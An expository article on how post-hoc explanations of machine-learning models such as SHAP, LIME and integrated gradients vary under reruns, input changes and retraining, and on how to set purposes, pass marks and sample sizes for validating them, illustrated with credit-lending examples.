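# How post-hoc explanations of AI models fail under small changes, and how to validate them before deployment

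## Post-hoc explanations and how to compare them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The method, together with its settings, is the explainer. People use explainers because the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow by reading the parameters. American consumer lenders also have a legal need for explanations, because a creditor that turns an applicant down must send a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

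Most explainers return a feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its part in the output. SHAP and LIME are the most studied explainers in credit scoring research, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes both as widely deployed in finance. Both usually rely on random sampling, so two runs can disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose application a credit model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. A lender who saw only the first run would have sent Alice three reasons, none of which appears in the second run's top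 three.

### One refused applicant, six kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender knows five things about an applicant: income, savings, debt, age and credit history. A real credit model would use all five in tangled ways. To keep the arithmetic visible, let this model's score be the smaller of income and savings, each counted in units of £20,000, with approval at a score of 2. The applicant earns £20,000 and has £60,000 saved, so income is 1, savings are 3, and the score is 1. The lender refuses. (The function and the two values come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where they show two respectable explainers parting company.)

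The simplest explainer is the input gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes and the rest stay put:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For this applicant, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for everything else, including savings, because an extra pound of savings doesn't change the smaller number. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the weights show which pixels matter, so they approximated the classifier around one image with a linear model and used the gradient as its weights. A saliency map is a heat map of the gradient's size at each pixel.

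Gradients go wrong where a model has flattened out. Take a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, though that feature produced the entire score. Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to deal with this. The method adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

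$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of no income and no savings, income is smaller than savings all along the line, so income again gets 1 and savings get 0.

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, by way of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Imagine feeding the applicant's features to the model one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival:

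$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the remaining features take values from other rows, called the background data. If the background data is a single row with no income and no savings, adding income first leaves the score at 0, and adding savings then raises it to 1. If savings are added first, the score rises to 1 only when income is added. Averaging over the two orders attributes one half to each feature, whereas integrated gradients attributed everything to income. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred integrated gradients, their own method, for other reasons, but thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer here.

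The background data strongly affect the explanation. Replacing the blank row with a person who has the applicant's income and no savings gives savings a score of 1 and income a score of 0. If that person instead has the applicant's savings and no income, the scores swap. SHAP averages over the background rows, so the explanation depends on which kind of person is more common in the sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explainers that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the model's output; an absent feature must score zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. The theorem holds for a given $v$ and does not determine which background data to use. Hwang and colleagues note that an exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each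 of $d$ features, or 524,288 per feature for a model with twenty features. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use only a sample of the subsets.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. In its basic form, LIME switches features off at random, records the model's output for each altered copy, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms, whose coefficients are the explanation. For the refused applicant, the score is 1 when income and savings are both on and 0 otherwise. Weighting all the copies equally gives coefficients of one half each and an intercept of minus one quarter, so the fitted model predicts 0.75 when both are on, where the true score is 1. Concentrating the weights tightly on the nearest copies gives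 coefficients of 1 each, so changing only the proximity setting doubles the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values, and that version is Kernel SHAP.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that an outcome occurred because certain variables had certain values, and that the outcome would have been different if those values had been different and all else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The explanation does not give the variables scores. This applicant would have got the loan with an income of £40,000. No amount of extra saving would have helped, even though SHAP with the blank row gave savings half the credit. The two results are compatible. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), the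 description of the SHAP chart for loan applicants warns that it "does not predict what happens if you change your factors".

People can also read too much into counterfactual explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 by then makes no difference. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation.

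Influence functions explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from robust statistics. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the error on one prediction would change if a given training example were given slightly more weight or removed. If the lender had trained its model on past loans, the applicant would get a list of past borrowers, each with a score. Under the sign convention in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing that borrower from the training data would lower the model's confidence in this prediction.

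### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability, which many papers call robustness, is how little an explanation changes under a stated change of input, model or random seed. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating faithfulness with plausibility. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge is weighing a prediction of reoffending.

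An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, an explainer that gives every applicant the same scores, with the day of the week at the top, is perfectly stable, but its explanations are neither true of the model nor believable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019) shows formally that a constant explanation, even a nonsensical one, gets the best possible result on its measure of sensitivity to the input.

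An explanation can be faithful to a model and still seem absurd. Suppose a lending model has learned an accidental pattern in its training data and applies one rule to even reference numbers and another to odd ones. A faithful explainer has to name different features for two otherwise identical applicants with the same score, and a loan officer would find both explanations absurd. Such explanations can be useful because they reveal flaws in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, so the classifier was untrustworthy despite its accuracy.

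A text generator trained only to imitate explanations that people wrote offers only plausibility. If it also samples its words, it may attribute a loan refusal to debt on one run and to a short credit history on the next. Both explanations would sound sensible, but neither would have any connection to the lender's model. This problem is common with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still fail to capture the computation that influenced the output.

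Asking people whether an explanation is right does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. An explainer could highlight random ordinary words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would then be more inclined to accept the correct predictions and would do better at their task, even though the highlights were meaningless.

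Automated measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results. One kind checks whether an explanation's scores predict how the output changes when the input changes. Another keeps only the top features and checks whether the prediction holds, and a third deletes the top features and checks whether the prediction collapses. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

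### What can change while the prediction stays the same

A post-hoc explanation can change when the input, the model or the explainer's own sampling changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) built pairs of images that look identical and get the same label from the model but very different saliency maps. A lender that retrains its model may get another from the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well but may work differently, and that model may refuse the same applicant for different reasons. SHAP's explanations can also vary with the background rows it draws, and LIME's with the altered copies of the input it generates.

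Swapping SHAP for LIME also changes the explanation, but this disagreement between methods doesn't show that either is unstable. The refused applicant got different scores from different explainers because each defines a feature's contribution to the output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that 21 had often run into such disagreements.

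Variation from sampling is noise, since the model and the applicant stay the same. Variation with the input is harder to judge. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a working assumption in the field that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that the model's behaviour may vary abruptly from one input to the next, in which case a faithful explanation also varies. Which view is right depends on how smooth the model is near the input. Bove and colleagues are clearly right about the model with the even and odd reference numbers, for which a stable explanation would be false.

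### Measures for comparing two explanations

Take a model that uses all five of the applicant's features, and two runs of one explainer on it.

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Debt | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Age | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Savings | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| Credit history | 0.098 | 0.100 |

Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$, compares the scores directly and is 0 for identical explanations. The other measures first rank the features by the absolute value of their scores.

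Spearman rank correlation compares the two whole rankings. With $r_i$ and $r'_i$ for the ranks of feature $i$, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A close relative, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of features that keep their order and subtracts those that switch. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as more sensitive to local swaps.

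Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that two explanations have in common. Jaccard distance uses the same two sets, $A$ and $B$, but divides by the number of distinct features in either one:

$$D_J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The top three features are {income, debt, age} in run A and {savings, debt, history} in run B. The sets share one feature, debt, out of five distinct features, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

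Rank-biased overlap looks at the order within the lists as well. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, where the first places matter most. It takes the overlap $A_\ell$ of the top $\ell$ features at each depth and averages the overlaps with weights that shrink further down. In the version of Hwang and colleagues, with $p = 1 - 1/d$,

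$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d$$

and they report one minus this number as a distance.

| Measure | Identical explanations | Runs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.0055 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | −0.5 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.33 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rank-biased overlap, as a distance | 0 | 0.39 |

The Euclidean distance is about 2.4% of the length of run A's score vector, so anyone who logged only that number would pass the explainer, even though the applicant would get two letters with only one reason in common. Relying on the ranking alone can also mislead, because the five scores are nearly equal and their order depends on differences in the third decimal place. It would be fairer to report that no feature stands out. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) builds a measure based on whether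 an explainer can reliably distinguish between features' scores.

Rank-based distances are also nearly impossible to interpret without their attainable range or a comparison against shuffled rankings. For k = 3, the Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and exchanging a single feature already gives 0.5. The distance of 0.39 from rank-biased overlap is close to the worst case. With five features and this weighting, completely reversing the order gives only 0.47, because two lists of the same five features must overlap further down.

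None of the rank-based measures detects a change of sign, so signs need a separate check. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 19 of whom counted a change of direction as disagreement. One described two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy pushed towards refusing a loan or towards granting it. All but one of the 25 also said that score values from different methods are not comparable, so Euclidean distance is only suitable for comparing explanations from the same method.

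Counterfactuals can be compared by the Jaccard distance between the sets of features they change, since they have no scores to rank. Influence scores can be compared with the rank-based measures by ranking training examples instead of features, as Ghorbani and colleagues did.

### The order of the tests

Bove and colleagues would assess faithfulness first, since developers can do it without users and every other finding depends on it, but there is a practical case for comparing repeated runs before that. If two runs on one applicant differ by 0.8, a difference of 0.8 between two similar applicants can't be attributed to their applications, and a faithfulness result from one run may not hold for the next. Faithfulness still has to be tested, because the explainer that always ranks the day of the week first passes every stability test. When an explainer fails on changed inputs or a new model,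 developers also need to test faithfulness before blaming the explainer, because the model's own behavior may have changed abruptly.

Before any test, the validator fixes the purpose of the explanation, the pass mark and the number of cases. The tests then run in this order:

1. Repeat the explanation with the model and the input fixed. Does the same case get the same explanation twice?
2. Change the input slightly. Do near-identical applicants with the same outcome get similar explanations?
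3. Retrain or replace the model. Do the reasons for a decision survive a new model that makes the same decision?
4. Check the explanation against the model's behaviour. Does the model actually use the features at the top of the list?

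## Setting the purpose, pass mark and sample size before testing

A validator can't test the requirement that "explanations must be stable" without specifying a target that should stay the same, a modifier that changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. These three elements come from a definition of robustness cited in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025). For a lender's refusal letter, the target could be the three reasons given, the modifier a new random seed, and the tolerance zero changed reasons. A different use of the same explainer would need a different target, modifier and tolerance, so the validator has to start with what the explanation is for.

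*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. By that definition, a SHAP chart can be an explanation for an engineer but not for the applicant.

### What the explanation is for

A useful statement of purpose includes a failure statement, meaning something false that the explanation would lead its reader to believe.

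| Purpose | False belief that counts as failure | Should leave the explanation alone | Should alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The model ignores the reference number (it uses it) | A new random seed | Retraining that removes the flaw |
| Notice of reasons to a refused applicant | Debt was a principal reason (it hardly affected the score) | A new seed, or a fresh sample of background rows | A new model that refuses for other reasons |
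| Advice on what to change | An income of £40,000 will be enough (the lender refuses again) | A new seed, or retraining before the applicant reapplies | A change in the applicant's circumstances that makes another route easier |
| Locating a lesion | The lesion is here (it is elsewhere) | Slightly different brightness | Shifting the image sideways |

Retraining appears in both right-hand columns. A notice of reasons explains a decision the lender has already made, so it is acceptable for a retrained model to produce different reasons. Advice is about a future decision, which the lender may make with a retrained model. An applicant who spends a year following the advice needs it to still hold when she reapplies.

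The lesion row also involves an unstated choice about who the explanation is for. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A saliency map that highlights the mark doesn't help the radiologist find the lesion, but it shows the engineer what the classifier relies on. Schuster and Boge add that someone debugging a model wants more detail about how it works, while someone deciding whether to trust a prediction generally wants a simpler account.

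When an explanation is meant as advice, the validator shouldn't require near-identical people to get near-identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Users can change their pictures only by a limited amount, so the advice must be to darken the person if they are somewhat darker than the background, and to lighten them if they are somewhat lighter. Somewhere in between, the advice must switch. An explanation that changed continuously would pass through a point where it recommended neither change, and a user at that point would get no help even though either change would have worked.

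Fokkema and colleagues proved a general version. For any way of measuring what the user gains from a changed output, there is a continuous model for which no feature attribution can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards a change that helps. The problem doesn't arise for some models, including linear ones, and an explainer can also avoid it by returning several options at once. A validator testing advice should therefore expect some justified reversals between similar inputs, and should count a reversal as a failure only if the advice doesn't work. The theorem does not justify an explainer giving different advice on two runs with the same picture.

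### Methods before objectives

Few explainers come with a failure statement. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before settling on objectives or claims that an experiment could refute. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as containing any formal definition of an explainability objective. It also found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, because the model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of just 25.

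In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers, about 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. About 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

LIME is one of their examples of an undefined objective, because its definition does not state what aspect of the explanation the proximity setting should control. We therefore cannot use the definition to decide which of the refused applicant's two sets of LIME coefficients is right. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations a better example to follow, because someone can check whether a change is "the smallest change that alters the prediction".

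Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no measure of progress as clear as predictive accuracy, which deep learning had throughout. This is their answer to the objection that deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did well. The answer is convincing, and it suggests that a validator can supply the missing measure for one explainer and one use without waiting for the field.

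*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) argues that no explainer works for every task, which would mean a validator can't skip this step by finding one. It draws on the histories of three families of explainers, for images, text and graphs. In each family, researchers first showed a method working in a simple setting, later experiments cast doubt on it, and further experiments gave conflicting results. For text, many researchers had treated a model's attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a computation, as a measure of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace found that they could often shuffle the weights without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the design of that test, and Vashishth and colleagues then reported that attention explains better on some language tasks than on others. These three histories can't prove that a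 universal explainer is impossible, but a proof does show that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on for one common kind of question.

### The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

People often use a feature's score to guess what would happen if the feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chances or whether a diagnosis would change without the watermark on the X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for a broad class of explainers such guesses can be no better than chance.

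The class consists of explainers that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the property described earlier for integrated gradients, except that SHAP's baseline output is an average over the background data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the same as it would be if that feature's function were the whole model.

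The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and at least part of the baseline, even a single training example, lies outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

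Now suppose someone sees only the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls as income increases a little. Let $a$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and $b$ the same for the least favourable falling model. The theorem gives

$$a + b \le 1$$

which a coin toss already achieves.

For example, suppose the applicant has an income of 1, in units of £20,000, and the background data is a single row with an income of 3. Under model A, the score equals income up to 2, then falls steadily to 0 at 3. Under model B, the score falls steadily from 2 at an income of 0 to 0 at an income of 2, and stays there. Neither model uses any other feature. Both give the applicant a score of 1 and the background row a score of 0, so every complete and linear explainer must attribute 1 − 0 = 1 to income in both cases. Yet an extra pound raises her score under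 model A and lowers it under model B. The attribution depends on the model's score at an income of 3, which is irrelevant to whether earning slightly more would help her.

A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

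No sensible lender would use model B, and a lender can exclude it by requiring that the score never fall as income rises. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the applicant doesn't need SHAP to know whether to raise or lower their income, because the constraint already determines the answer.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular model. To find out what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy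 copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

They advise defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To establish the right answers in their experiments, they moved one feature through 20 values and looked at the output. That took 20 evaluations per feature, while their SHAP settings for tabular data called for 500 sampled subsets and 100 background rows. Direct testing takes many more evaluations when many features change together. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they estimate that a test needs roughly 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of real dependence without ever raising a false alarm.

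A validator can therefore rule out some uses of SHAP before testing. If the failure statement concerns what would happen after a change, as it does for advice, SHAP scores alone can't support the explanation. This limit affects a notice of reasons less directly, because the notice describes a decision already made.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a weaker requirement. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Both methods become informative for simple enough models, such as trees with a known maximum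 depth or functions whose gradients can't change quickly.

The positive half of this result is of little practical use to lenders. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses samples of more than $2^K$ points, and a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 can amount to a single tree of depth 3,000, for which the proof would use more than $2^{3000}$ points. Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations may be tolerable in debugging, where an engineer can check a false lead with little effort, but are a problem in legal and safety-critical settings.

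### Setting a pass mark

The overlap expected by chance determines how poor a top-3 overlap of one third is. If two lists each contain $k$ of $n$ features picked at random, they share $k^2/n$ features on average. With ten features and top-3 lists, that is 0.9 features.

| Features shared by two random top-3 lists, out of ten | Probability | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | −0.43 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
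| 2 | 17.5% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1 |

The last column comes from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, who wanted to compare the features that a selection procedure picks on different runs. With $r$ features in common, the index is

$$I = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

so that 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means identical lists. For several runs, the usual summary is the average over all pairs. Chance agreement depends heavily on the number of features. With only five, random top-3 lists share 1.8 features on average and can't share fewer than one. With a hundred, they share 0.09.

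According to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), Kuncheva proposed treating values above 0.5 as high stability. With ten features, two shared reasons out of three would qualify. That standard is too lax for a refused applicant, because one of her three reasons would still depend on the random seed, and random lists would meet it 18% of the time. Chance agreement sets a minimum for the pass mark, but the mark itself has to come from the failure statement, for example that all three reasons must match, or that the first reason must.

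Random lists are also too easy a comparison when a few features dominate the model. If income and debt head the list for nearly everyone, explanations of two unrelated applicants will share those two features, so a high overlap between runs shows little about how the explainer handles an individual applicant. The validator can measure this shared overlap by comparing the explanations of randomly paired applicants. If a test compares scores or whole rankings instead of top-k lists, the validator can use random draws from a Dirichlet or Mallows model as the reference.

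Near-duplicate features complicate the count, because an explainer may list "savings balance" on one run and the almost identical "total deposits" on the next. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give credit for such swaps. On all 16,384 pairs of sets drawn from seven features, these measures differed strongly from the unadjusted one. Whether to give credit depends on the purpose. The swap hardly matters to an applicant, but an engineer looking for the column that contains an error needs the right one.

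If an explanation is meant to help people do a task, it should be tested against a stronger baseline than no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues this, citing evidence on placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. If users do better with a placebic explanation than with none, then an improvement over no explanation is little evidence that the explanation's content helped.

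### How many cases to test

Once each case has a verdict of pass or fail, the number of cases follows from the failure rate that the validator wants to rule out. If the true rate is $\pi$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $\pi$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run:

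$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend the exact version of this formula for planning small medical trials, and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no adverse events. The same warning applies to explainers. Thirty clean cases are compatible with up to 9.5% of letters being misleading. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean cases.

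A good explainer can easily miss a clean run, so the validator may want to allow for a few failures. Each one allowed raises the number of cases:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The validator has to choose a row before testing. Someone who starts with 299 cases, sees a failure, and then extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

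The number of cases needed grows quickly as the true rate gets closer to the limit. According to tables in *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, if the true rate is 5%, 456 cases are needed to get the expected 95% upper bound down to 7%, and 1,564 to get it down to 6%.

Running an explanation method ten times on each of 30 applicants shows how much the explanations vary for those people, but the sample size is still 30, not 300. The applicants should be a random sample of those who will receive explanations, which for a notice of reasons means refused applicants. Old applications are fine for checking whether repeated runs give the same explanation, since the check doesn't require knowing whether anyone repaid a loan.

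### Failures that an average conceals

An average overlap of 0.9 could mean that 30% of applicants have one of their three reasons replaced, or that 90% get identical lists and the other 10% get lists with nothing in common. Both explainers would get the same result under a pass mark on the average, which is a good reason to count failing cases instead.

An explainer can meet an overall limit on failures and still fail often for one group. Suppose 5% of a lender's refused applicants are self-employed, and the explainer misleads 18% of them and nobody else. The overall failure rate is 0.9%, which meets a 1% limit. A random sample of 300 refused applicants would contain about 15 who are self-employed, and even if all 15 passed, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be 18%.

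The rule of 3/n also applies within each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for separate age and gender groups. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of four groups takes about 300 cases with no failures from each, or 1,200 in total. The validator should choose the groups in advance, based on the failure statement and on what might make the explainer fail, such as unusual combinations of features or scores close to the cut-off.

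Requiring zero failures in every group soon becomes unreasonable as the number of groups grows. An explainer that fails once in a thousand cases has only a 5% chance of getting through ten groups of 300 without a failure, so a plan with many groups should allow some failures and use larger samples. If a group is too small for a larger sample, the validator can still report the upper bound on its failure rate. For instance, forty cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 7%, and whoever makes the release decision should know this.

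## Repeating an explanation with the model and input fixed

If a lender generates two explanations of the same refusal by the same model, any difference between them comes from the explainer. The validator doesn't need to know whether either explanation is right, so a rerun test is the easiest test to interpret, though it is also easy to pass by accident.

### Where the randomness comes from

LIME's randomness comes from the altered copies of the input. For tabular data, LIME draws these copies from a normal distribution for each feature (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*). Before fitting its linear model, LIME picks a few features, usually with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The next call draws different copies, so the selected features and their coefficients can both change. *S-LIME* (2021), which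 introduces a modified version of LIME, reports 100 runs of ordinary LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run requested five features, but LIME selected only three consistently.

SHAP randomly samples both background rows and feature subsets. By default, the Kernel SHAP explainer in the SHAP software package uses 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature. That covers every subset when there are eleven or fewer features, so only the background rows vary between runs. With twenty features, it covers 2,088 of more than a million subsets.

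For the refused applicant described earlier, the random draw of background rows can change which feature has the highest score. Savings gets the whole score when the background row has her income and no savings, and income gets it when the row has her savings and no income. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants match the first row and half match the second. If the background includes all of them, the two features tie at 0.5 each. With 100 rows drawn at random, income's score is usually between 0.4 and 0.6, and two runs have different leading features about 42% of the time.

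Drawing 1,000 rows brings both scores closer to one half, but runs still disagree about the leading feature 47% of the time. This is slightly more often than with 100 rows, because exact ties are rarer. If the past applicants were split 60 to 40 instead, 100 rows would put the wrong feature first in fewer than 2% of runs. A ranking's stability therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the gap between features.

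### The rerun test

1. Save the trained model, its preprocessing, the input and all the explainer's settings.
2. Run the explainer $R$ times, with a new seed and newly drawn background rows or altered copies each time.
3. For SHAP, check that the scores plus the base value add up to the same model output in every run.
4. Compare all $R(R-1)/2$ pairs of runs, using the measure and pass mark chosen in advance.
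5. Give each case one verdict, and count the failing cases.

The saved settings should include the software version. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package has selected ten features for the explanation by default, so an upgrade alone could change the explanations of a model with more than ten features.

Step 3 catches a model that has changed by mistake. When Hwang and colleagues compared neural-network explanations from separate sessions, the reconstructed outputs differed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they couldn't attribute the differences between the explanations to the background alone.

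The test has to vary the random seed, even if the deployed system keeps it fixed. With a fixed seed, every run makes the same random draws and gives the same explanation, so a method can easily pass by accident when another seed might have given the applicant different reasons. Fixing the seed in deployment lets an auditor reproduce the letter, but it also lets a lender try several seeds and keep the explanation it prefers. Setting a seed may not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed setting had no effect on which subsets it sampled.

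Five runs give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs aren't independent because they share runs. Five runs can also miss instability. If an explainer ranks a different feature first in one run out of ten, all five runs will have the same top feature 59% of the time. With ten runs this falls to 35%, and with twenty to 12%.

### Earlier work on LIME

Visani and colleagues proposed two indices of how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the share of features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap. They tested the indices on a credit model trained with data from several Italian financial institutions, running LIME ten times for one applicant and keeping seven features. The explanations were consistent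 with reasonable settings, but differed on every run when the neighbourhood width and regression penalty were badly chosen. Calculating the indices took about eleven seconds on a laptop.

The coefficient index counts any overlap between intervals as agreement. Using fewer altered copies widens the intervals and makes them more likely to overlap, so a noisier explainer can get a high value. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME can pass both checks and still give an explanation that isn't close to the model. A follow-up, *OptiLIME* (2020), therefore looks for the most stable settings that still give an adequate local fit.

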